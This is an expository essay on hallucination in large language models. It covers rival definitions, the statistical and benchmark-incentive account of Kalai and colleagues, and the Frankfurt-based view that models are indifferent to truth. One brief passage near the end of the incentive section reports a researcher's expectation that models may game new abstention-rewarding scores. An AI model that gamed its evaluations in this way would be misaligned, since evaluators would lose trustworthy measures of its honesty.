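# Hallucination in Large Language Models: Accuracy Error or Structural Epistemic Failure

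## What counts as hallucination, and what "structural" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers are usually fluent and often correct, but some are fluent, specific and false. A chatbot may, for example, cite a book or court case that doesn't exist. Researchers use *hallucination* to mean plausible model output that is false or unsupported. *Fabrication* is hallucination that invents specific content, such as a reference, a quotation or a date.

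Researchers disagree about what sort of failure hallucination is. Some treat it as error that better training and tests can reduce. Others call it "structural" and think something would still be wrong with a model that almost never made a mistake. Much of the argument is over whether hallucination is structural, but writers use the word for quite different claims.

### How a model produces an answer

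A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where every factor also depends on the user's question.

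Engineers call the picking step *sampling*. Its settings change how varied the output is, but none of them adds a check on truth, as Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) stress in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that a model has to give the title of a dissertation whose first word is "Probabilistic", and that it gives "Boosting" a probability of 40%, "Probabilistic" 35% and "Efficient" 25%. Plain sampling starts the title correctly about one time in three. A lower "temperature" exaggerates the differences between the probabilities, so at a temperature of 0.5 they become roughly 46%, 36% and 18%. "Greedy" decoding always takes the most likely token, so it starts this title wrongly every time. Two other settings, top-k and nucleus sampling, discard unlikely tokens before the model picks one.

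A model's probabilities come from two stages of training. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model to give higher probability to what people wrote in an enormous body of text. In *post-training*, they adjust its behaviour with feedback and rewards. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two common steps in post-training. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then reward it according to a second model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer.

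This works for well-documented facts. Many documents give Einstein's birthday, so the true date is also the likely continuation, and large models seldom get it wrong. Errors become more common when the training text has little about a fact. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of who is accountable for model output, points out that a database with no matching record returns nothing, whereas a language model always returns something. The model's output can be "I don't know". Declining to answer is called *abstention*, and the model generates it like any other string of tokens, when training has made it likely enough.

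The sampling procedure is the same whether the answer turns out true or false. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) concludes that "hallucination" is only a label that a person puts on an output afterwards. That is a fair description of the sampling step, but it doesn't settle the empirical question of whether anything inside the model differs between true and false answers.

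### False about the world, or unfaithful to a document

"False or unsupported" covers two different failures, and Huang and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a model writes that building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction. This is a failure of *factuality*, because there is no evidence that such an animal ever existed. In the second, a model summarises a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary puts it in the mountains. This is a failure of *faithfulness*, and would be even if the passage were wrong about the Nile.

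The same sentence can count as a hallucination by one standard and not by the other. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

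Their remedy is to require every evaluator to name a reference world (a document, a database, the facts at large) and a rule for which source prevails when sources conflict. Each claim in the output is then judged true, false or unknown, and the output counts as hallucinated if at least one claim is false. This definition fits poorly with an older usage, also in their history of the term, in which a summary is hallucinated whenever it contains material that the document does not support, even if that material is correct. Under the new definition, an unsupported but correct addition would be "unknown" unless the evaluator stipulates that anything missing from the document counts as false. Whether a true statement can be defective because it lacks support is close to the centre of the whole dispute.

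### Where the word came from

In computer vision, "hallucination" began as the name of something useful. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a "face hallucination" algorithm in 1999: it took a blurry picture of a face and filled in plausible detail. The detail was invented, and that was the point. Later the word also came to cover distorted or made-up elements in computer-generated pictures, according to Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*

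The word "hallucination" acquired its negative sense in machine translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Summarisation researchers then applied it to passages in a summary that the source did not support. Chatbots often had no source document, so the word was increasingly used for false statements about the world.

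Researchers have never agreed on what "hallucination" means. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) examined 103 publications and found no consistent definition. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) collected definitions from many fields, some of which include bias and plagiarism. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed papers from five leading conferences and found that only 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors it also surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

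Kim and colleagues do not count the reply "I'm not sure, but maybe it was *Boosting*" as a hallucination, since it comes with a warning, but a study that scores every wrong title as a hallucination would. Two published hallucination rates may therefore differ because of the models or merely because of the definitions.

Many people would drop the word "hallucination". A hallucinating person perceives something that isn't there, and Tshilidzi Marwala objected in 2025, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, that a language model doesn't perceive anything. Marwala suggests "model confabulation", among other terms. In medicine, confabulation means telling false stories to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive, which does seem a better fit. But the term still comes from human brain disorders, and von Csefalvay, in *Just noise in the neurons*, thinks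 it "just as bad". Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" only for errors that persist however the question is reworded. They also cite a survey in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication". "Hallucination" remains the common umbrella term, and using it need not imply that a model perceives anything.

### One question, five answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports how three chatbots answered the question "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" on 9 May 2025. None of them searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", at Harvard in 2005. Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", at MIT in 2007.

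All three titles and all three years are wrong. The title page of Kalai's *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (2001) is dated 16 May 2001 and has the Carnegie Mellon report number CMU-CS-01-132. ChatGPT did name the right university. Each wrong title is plausible for such a dissertation, so a reader without the document could not tell that it was wrong.

Now imagine five replies to the same question.

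| Reply | Is the title right? | What can a reader check? |
|---|---|---|
| A. The correct title, citing report CMU-CS-01-132 | Yes | A real document that confirms it |
| B. The correct title and nothing else | Yes | Nothing |
| C. The correct title, citing an interview that never took place | Yes | A source that does not exist |
| D. "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | No | Nothing |
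| E. "I don't know" | No title given | Nothing to check |

A grader who only compares titles with an answer key gives A, B and C full marks and gives D and E none. This grading misses most of what a reader would care about. Reply C contains a fabrication even though its title is right, and reply D, unlike reply E, is misleading.

Reply B is the hard case because two models could produce the same text in different ways. One might give the true title because it occurred often enough in the training text to be the most likely continuation, while the other might have sampled "Probabilistic" by chance. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and in three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. With enough attempts, a guess of this kind will hit the right day, and that true answer will have been produced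 in the same way as the wrong ones.

*Attribution* means linking a statement to a source that a reader can check. *Grounding* means that the statement depends on evidence that bears on its truth. Only reply A has attribution, but B might be grounded in the training text. A's title might be right by chance, and its reference might have come from somewhere else.

A statement can be true without support, and it can also be false despite decent support. Microsoft's website lists the same thesis, with the same report number and abstract, under the title *Better Computers for Better People*. A chatbot that cited this entry would be giving a real, respectable source for a title that does not match the title page.

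### Three meanings of "structural"

The mildest structural claim is that hallucination is a *predictable result of the training objective*. Kalai and colleagues accept this. On their statistical account, fitting a model to text produces some errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) calls hallucination a "structural byproduct of deep learning" and compares it to the optical illusions that come with normal human vision. Even if hallucination is predictable, it may be preventable, just as paint can keep iron from rusting in the rain.

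A much stronger claim is that hallucination is provably unavoidable. *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (2024) argues from computability theory and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that no change of architecture, data or fact-checking can eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues reject the general claim with a counterexample. A system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates. It would be a poor chatbot, but it shows that any proof of inevitability has to assume that the system must attempt more than this one does.

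The remaining claim concerns *warrant*, which is what entitles someone to assert or believe something, as distinct from whether it is true. Here "structural" means that even the true outputs lack warrant. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that language models normally produce ungrounded text, and that a statement comes out correct when the pattern of probabilities happens to match the facts. They coin the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence. If they are right, replies B and D both lack warrant, and so could the answers of a model that got every dissertation title right.

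A person can hold one of these claims and deny the others. Kalai and colleagues accept predictability and deny inevitability. Someone might think that every possible model will make some mistakes and still hold that its well-grounded answers have warrant, much as people do with doctors. And someone who thinks that model output lacks warrant doesn't need an impossibility theorem. Different evidence also bears on each claim. Falling error rates count against a pessimistic reading of predictability, but not against the claim about warrant, which isn't about how often models are wrong.

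Some writers mix these senses. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply to Kalai and colleagues that hallucination is "an architectural inevitability of the transformer model", the network design behind most current language models. Yet they report that an external checker, which they call a Licensing Oracle, stopped all the false answers in their tests by blocking claims it could not validate. So hallucination may be inevitable, in their sense, for a transformer on its own, but a product built around one can avoid it. Their disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is partly about wording, but the substantive part is whether a transformer has any usable internal signal of what information it lacks. Ackermann and Emanuilov say it has none, while the proposal to reward models for expressing uncertainty depends on such a signal.

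Three broad views have developed around these claims. The *incentive view*, which Kalai and colleagues defend, is that hallucination is statistical error that persists because scoring rewards guessing. The *indifference view* is that models produce text without concern for truth, which makes even their true statements defective. Several works, including *Machine Bullshit* (2025), take this idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for truth. The *answerability view* is that the core failure is coherent text tied to no source and to no speaker who answers for it. Answering for a claim means having to give reasons for it, correct it and bear the consequences if it fails. Jovanović (2026) describes hallucination in these terms in *The Hallucination Regime* and denies that it is "a simple accuracy bug".

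## The view that hallucination is error rewarded by training and testing

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". "Production Guild of Great Britain" would have been a right answer, and "I don't know" would also have been right in a sense.

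The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and revises the 2025 preprint that supplied the dissertation example. Kalai, Nachum and Edwin Zhang worked on it at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They trace the PGGB answers to two stages of training. Pretraining produces some falsehoods even when the text is entirely true. Post-training could remove them, but developers compare and choose models using tests on which guessing scores better than admitting ignorance.

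### From generating text to judging it

The argument about pretraining starts from a simpler task, labeling a text valid or invalid. Computer scientists have studied yes/no classification for decades and understand fairly well when it fails. Anyone can turn a language model into a classifier by labeling a text valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. If the probabilities don't separate true birthdays from false ones, the model will classify birthdays badly and also generate false ones.

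To make this exact, let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. The training text comes from V alone, which is an assumption in the model's favour. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate, meaning the total probability that it gives to texts in E.
- err_iiv is its misclassification rate on an "is it valid?" test. Half of the test items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Tossing a coin would give a misclassification rate of 50%.
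- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives them and the total share that they have in the training distribution.

In a simple example, one person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. No date reaches the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid, including the true one. It is right about all the errors and wrong about the one valid date, which makes err_iiv 50%. Because no date is above the cut-off, δ is zero. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365,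 also about 99.7%.

The proof of the general case treats texts above and below the cut-off separately. The model generates each erroneous text above the cut-off with probability greater than 1/|E|, but that text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification test. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. Below the cut-off, the classifier's mistakes are valid texts to which the model assigns too little probability. If δ is small, the model assigns low-probability texts as a group about the same total probability as the training distribution does. Hardly any of that total can go to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

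The argument therefore depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Pretraining minimises a loss, which is a penalty for giving low probability to text that people wrote. If a model gives its favoured texts too much probability as a group, it could lower the loss by multiplying those probabilities by a factor slightly below 1 and rescaling so that the total is still 1. δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, so it is zero when the model has settled at a minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. A small δ is a much weaker condition than calibration in the usual sense, which requires confidence to match accuracy at every level. The 2025 preprint also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement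 learning was less so.

Some models never err, and the bound has to allow for them. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on Kalai's MIT lecture, work through several. A perfect copy of the training distribution makes no errors because that distribution contains none, and the bound allows for this because such a copy also classifies almost perfectly. A model that always outputs "I don't know" also makes no errors, and the bound allows for it because its δ is close to 1. It models what people write very badly, since it puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training text. This is why the authors hold that hallucination is inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. Post-training can break the calibration on which the bound relies, and it must do so to stop hallucination.

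The bound works in one direction only. Poor classification guarantees errors, but good classification doesn't guarantee their absence.

### Facts that appear once

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling has rules, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it predict the next person's. For facts like birthdays, the bound takes a form that researchers could in principle measure.

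A fact is a *singleton* if it appears exactly once in the training data. The *singleton rate* is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, counting repeats. If ten sentences give birthdays, eight for Einstein and one each for two people mentioned nowhere else, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, so a model trained on data with a 20% singleton rate for birthdays should hallucinate on at least roughly 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals appear repeatedly, so their singleton rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

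The errors in the theorem are about people missing from the training data, so it doesn't require models to forget what they have read only once. It uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing for estimating how much a sample has missed. If one in five of the birthdays collected so far belongs to someone who came up only once (a singleton), then about one in five of the next batch will belong to someone new. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training can't depend on a date that isn't in the data, so the date can be treated as if it were picked at random after training ends.

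The same supplement describes a learner that nearly meets the bound. It memorises every fact it has seen. For an unseen person it outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the training distribution does for that person, and otherwise picks a date at random. It is perfectly calibrated but still hallucinates at about the singleton rate. So adding more "I don't know" to the training text would not by itself solve the problem, because a model that imitates the text doesn't learn to give that reply specifically for the facts it lacks.

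"At least 20%" is a rounded figure. The full theorem holds with 99% probability and subtracts some small terms, one of which depends on the number of training examples. With a billion examples, perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 20%, the lower bound on the hallucination rate is about 19%. With a million examples, it is only about 8%. The setting is also artificial, because each fact has one answer, one way of being written and no connection with any other fact. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2026 empirical study by Miao and Kearns whose results largely match the predicted relationship.

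### The awkward case of invented references

The theory has trouble explaining invented references, which may be the best-known kind of fabrication. Publications are seldom singletons, because a paper's title also appears on its author's web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. Going by the singleton rate, models should rarely get references wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and correctly point out that it doesn't contradict a lower bound, since a model can always do worse than the minimum.

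They suggest that the model may represent publications badly. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, even with the same data. Statisticians call this approximation error. Many language models of the 1980s and 1990s had it because they predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun came too early in the sentence. It must therefore be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Counting letters is a more recent example. DeepSeek-V3 processes "DEEPSEEK" as a few tokens, not as letters. When asked how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1.

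For references, though, the authors suggest poor representation but do not test it. Some evidence does point towards frequency. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references on scientific topics with a broad consensus were hallucinated, well below earlier figures, but calls this evidence "episodic". The singleton theorem explains invented birthdays well but does not yet explain invented books.

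Missing knowledge also doesn't explain every error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists and added a fact that ruled one of them out. A model might have to choose between Einstein and Fermi after reading that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. In one version of the test, eight set-ups of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose wrongly on between 2.5% and 37% of 2,925 questions. Models made many of these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues blame strong associations from pretraining, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, which override the detail that matters. The general bound covers these errors, since it applies to misclassification from any cause, but answering "I don't know"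 is a poor remedy when a model has the facts and misapplies them.

### How tests pay for guesses

Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training, which follows pretraining, has reduced hallucination considerably. To explain the hallucinations that remain, they look at how people grade models.

Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. The authors call their proof of this trivial. The result's importance depends on how many tests are scored this way, so they examined ten benchmarks, or standard tests, that featured on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025.

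Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, in which a model must repair real software and fails whether it submits a faulty repair or admits that it has none. The exception is WildBench, in which another language model scores replies to real chat requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some problems, including "hallucinations", gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a fabrication.

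Some tests reward abstention. One of them, BBQ, includes a question about which of two people probably planted a bomb. The story gives no clue, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. BBQ belongs to the same large collection as five of the ten benchmarks, but it appears on a separate safety leaderboard and not on the flagship one. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that another specialised hallucination test would probably not help much, because a model that abstained well would score better on that test but worse on nearly all the others.

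Results from two OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left almost nothing unanswered. GPT-5-mini was less accurate, with 16.0% right, but it got only 20.8% wrong and abstained on the other 63.2%. Its lower accuracy came from declining to guess rather than from knowing less, because when the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%.

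Preference-based rewards in post-training also encourage hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. That incentive would remain even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

### The guessing rule

An old remedy is to take points off for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

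p · 1 − (1 − p) · L

Answering has an expected score above zero, and is therefore better than abstaining, exactly when p > L/(1 + L). With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and a model should always answer. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9.

The hypothetical model in the previous section gave its most likely dissertation title a 40% chance of being correct. Under ordinary grading, answering has an expected score of 0.4. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the expected score falls to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the model does better to abstain.

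Several national exams have used such penalties, including older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. A prompt might say that errors lose 3 points, or that abstaining earns 75% credit, which sets the same threshold. Their reason is that the right penalty depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm and inventing the load limit of an elevator could do a lot. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that abstains often can score best under one penalty and a model that rarely abstains under another, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. If the test states the penalty, one model can be best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues would add these statements to the mainstream benchmarks instead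 of building new ones.

### An experiment with four models

To see whether the scoring makes a difference, the authors asked which kinds of test would favour a simple method of reducing hallucination. A model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and if not, the user gets "I don't know". In February 2026 the authors ran this consistency check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models, at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, with and without the rubric in the prompt.

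Without a stated rubric, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.49. Its score with a penalty of 1, which is accuracy minus the error rate, was 0.05, so it got about 44% of the questions wrong and left about 7% unanswered. With the consistency check, accuracy was 0.42 and the penalised score was 0.28, so it got about 14% wrong and left about 44% unanswered. The check removed roughly four wrong answers for every right one it lost. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would show just the drop from 0.49 to 0.42.

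The same subtraction works for the other models. Each cell gives the result without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rubric unstated | Errors, rubric unstated | Accuracy, prompt says to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% |

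The last column shows no loss of accuracy, but the technique also changes there. When the prompt says that errors carry no penalty, the check no longer replaces conflicting answers with "I don't know"; the model picks the better of its two answers. This is sensible once the prompt states the rule, and it is the paper's point, but the column doesn't show that a model can now abstain without losing accuracy.

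The check also raised GPT-5's score when the penalty was unstated, from 0.05 to 0.28 with a penalty of 1. Stating the penalty without the check raised the score from 0.05 to 0.18, because the model abstained more. With both, the score was 0.30.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered. A model that followed the guessing rule would have an expected score of at least zero, so all four were badly overconfident even though they were told the penalty for an error. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

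The experiment shows which scoring rules would make a developer want to adopt a hallucination-reducing technique, but it did not involve retraining a model. The paper's case that different scoring would lead developers to build models that fabricate less rests on an argument about incentives. Experiments that reward abstention during training, covered in a later section, test that claim more directly.

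### What counts as an error

In this theory, a response is either valid or an error depending only on its content, not on how the model produced it. If a model guesses a birthday at random and gets it right, the response belongs to V and counts as a success.

Kalai and colleagues chose this deliberately. Definitions of hallucination quickly become complicated, for example when a response contains several vague claims, and they wanted results that don't depend on resolving those complications. They compare the problem to a program that sorts pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. One can prove things about its error rate without deciding how to classify a picture that contains both. The theorem's strength is that it holds for any specified set of errors.

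The preprint also considers the rival definition of hallucination as output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Kalai and colleagues reply that their bound covers this as well, because a false statement can't be grounded in training text that is entirely true. This correctly shows that every error is ungrounded, but proponents of the rival definition worry mostly about statements that are true and still ungrounded, which the theory has no term for.

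A defender of the incentive view could reply that penalties still discourage guessing. A test can't identify a particular lucky guess, which scores a point, but a habit of guessing loses points over thousands of questions. This reply is good for blind guesses but weaker for educated ones. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, a model that is 60% likely to be right still gains by answering, and four in ten of those answers will be false. The reply also doesn't address a model that is right 99% of the time because the likeliest words are usually true. On the incentive view, such a model has almost no problem left. The indifference and answerability views dispute whether something is still wrong with it.

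The five replies about Kalai's dissertation show a related gap between the theory and its tests. Reply C gives the correct title but cites an invented interview as its source. It is an error under the theory, which counts any response containing a falsehood as an error. A grader that only compares titles would still give it full marks, however heavily it penalizes errors.

The authors list other limits. A biography counts as a single error whether it has one false date or twenty. A question may be ambiguous in ways the prompt doesn't reveal. The categories "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" leave out hedging, vague answers and clarifying questions, although "sometime in autumn" is often a better reply than either a date or a refusal. Perhaps most important in practice, people who use chatbots rarely state how confident they want an answer to be, and an open rubric shows only whether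 a model can adjust to stated stakes, not whether it can infer them.

### Objections from outside

Ackermann and Emanuilov object that incentives can affect only the surface expression of hallucination and "cannot touch its underlying cause", which they locate in the transformer architecture. Part of this objection does not apply to the incentive view, which holds that hallucination originates in pretraining and persists because of scoring. The two sides still disagree about how much post-training can reduce hallucination. Vempala, in a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, saw no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce it to zero.

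When told to guess, GPT-5-mini was right on about 22% of the questions it answered. When allowed to abstain, it was right on about 43%. Abstaining at random would have left the figure at about 22%, so something in the model was separating better answers from worse ones. The separation was crude, since more than half of the answers it still gave were wrong. This is evidence against the claim that a transformer has no usable signal of its own ignorance, but it is far from enough to support the hope of eliminating hallucination entirely.

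Models may also learn to exploit the new scoring as they exploited the old. The radio station KRWG (2026), summarising a news article in *Science*, reports that Hao Peng of the University of Illinois thinks even models trained to say "I don't know" are likely to "game the system". In the experiment, for example, at penalties of 3 and 9, a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten all four models without the check. Testing across the whole range of penalties partly guards against this, because the same model would score zero when errors carry no penalty.

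Permission to abstain may not be enough either. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models received 200 invented species names and a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. In 34% of the responses, the model assigned the made-up organism to a group anyway. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both are small models, which fits the claim that avoiding hallucination doesn't require a large one. Since all 57 models received the same prompt, the difference must come from how developers built and trained them. An instruction in a prompt can't replace training, and the proposed change to scoring will succeed only if developers respond to the new scores.

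In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, published by Live Science and Stuff, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield accepts the mathematics and agrees that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucination, but expects them to spoil the product for its users. Xing adds that the business incentives behind consumer AI favour fast, confident answers and that estimating confidence takes computing power. The consistency check, for example, runs the model three times for each question. The evidence on user experience is more mixed. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on nearly two thirds of the SimpleQA questions, but obscure trivia is a small part of what people ask a chatbot. Xing's objection extends the incentive view more than it rejects it, because customers can also sustain hallucination by rewarding guesses, and rewriting a benchmark's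 rubric would not change what customers reward.

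## The view that language models are indifferent to truth

A model that guesses a birthday and happens to get it right has made no error on the incentive view. Its guess is still faulty on the indifference view, whose account of the fault comes from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986.

### The liar and the bullshitter

A liar has to pay attention to the truth. To hide where the money is, for example, a liar must have a belief about where it is and steer the listener away from it. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a crowd that the people make their town wonderful. The politician has no idea whether this is true (perhaps the town just has a lot of natural resources) and doesn't mind, as long as the remark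 seems sincere.

Liars and bullshitters both pretend to be reporting the truth. A liar hides an attempt to make the listener believe something false, while a bullshitter hides the fact that, in Frankfurt's words, "the truth-values of his statements are of no central interest to him". Bullshit can therefore be true. A politician who says that a town's people make it wonderful, without caring whether they do, is bullshitting even if the claim is true. Frankfurt thought this indifference made bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying, since liars at least acknowledge the truth by working against it.

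Frankfurt's account combines a lack of concern for truth with an attempt to deceive people about what one is trying to do, but some of his examples seem to have only the lack of concern. In one, Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that she felt like a run-over dog. She was surely not trying to make him think she knew how such a dog feels.

### Soft and hard bullshit

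In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the Glasgow philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) use this gap to define two kinds of bullshit. They call any utterance bullshit if its speaker is indifferent to its truth. *Hard bullshit* is also intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, while *soft bullshit* is not. They are sure that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit and argue more tentatively that it produces hard bullshit.

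Their argument for soft bullshit covers two cases. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, they would match its design, and OpenAI designed it to produce text that resembles human writing. Such text will be true more often than chance would predict, because true sentences are often likely ones, but a skilled human bullshitter also says many true things because they are convincing. They conclude that ChatGPT is a soft bullshitter in both cases.

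The argument for hard bullshit starts from ChatGPT's training, which resembles artificial selection. Some philosophers hold that selection gives things functions, which are directed at goals much as intentions are. If ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, then its goal is to seem like someone with beliefs and an agenda, which misrepresents what it is doing. Hicks and colleagues also invoke Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict its behaviour. They think that people who assume ChatGPT wants to convey truth will predict its behaviour badly.

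"ChatGPT is bullshit" concedes that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind, but adds that even if ChatGPT intends nothing, its users do. A student who hands in a ChatGPT essay without caring whether it is true is bullshitting, and ChatGPT is well suited to that use.

Their view differs from the incentive view in claiming that a model "is bullshitting, even when it's right". The model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so the false ones don't come from a breakdown in how it normally works. Of the five replies about Kalai's dissertation, the one giving only the correct title would be soft bullshit just as much as the wrong one.

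They also argue that if a model isn't trying to represent the world at all, better information will serve only to make its text more convincing. The term "hallucination" suggests instead that the model misperceives the world, in which case better information should help.

### Rocks and speaking clocks

Hicks and colleagues notice a difficulty with calling ChatGPT a bullshitter if it has no intentions. A rock can't care about truth either, and they call it "patently absurd" to conclude that rocks are bullshitters. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful text itself and appears to perform speech acts.

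This answer doesn't go far enough. A telephone speaking clock also produces meaningful sentences without intending to convey the right time, so by the same reasoning it should be a soft bullshitter. Hardly anyone would accept that, because engineers built the clock so that its announcements depend on what time it is. If someone replaced the mechanism with a looped recording of "ten past four", it would make some sense to call the machine indifferent to the time, even though it had no intentions before the change either.

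The lack of intentions therefore can't support the charge on its own. The charge depends on how developers designed and trained the model. Hicks and colleagues make a claim about design when they contrast ChatGPT with pens and dictionaries, which bullshitters can use but which nobody designed to make bullshit succeed. But such a claim may be true of some models and not others, and may stop being true when developers change their methods.

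### Training for correct answers

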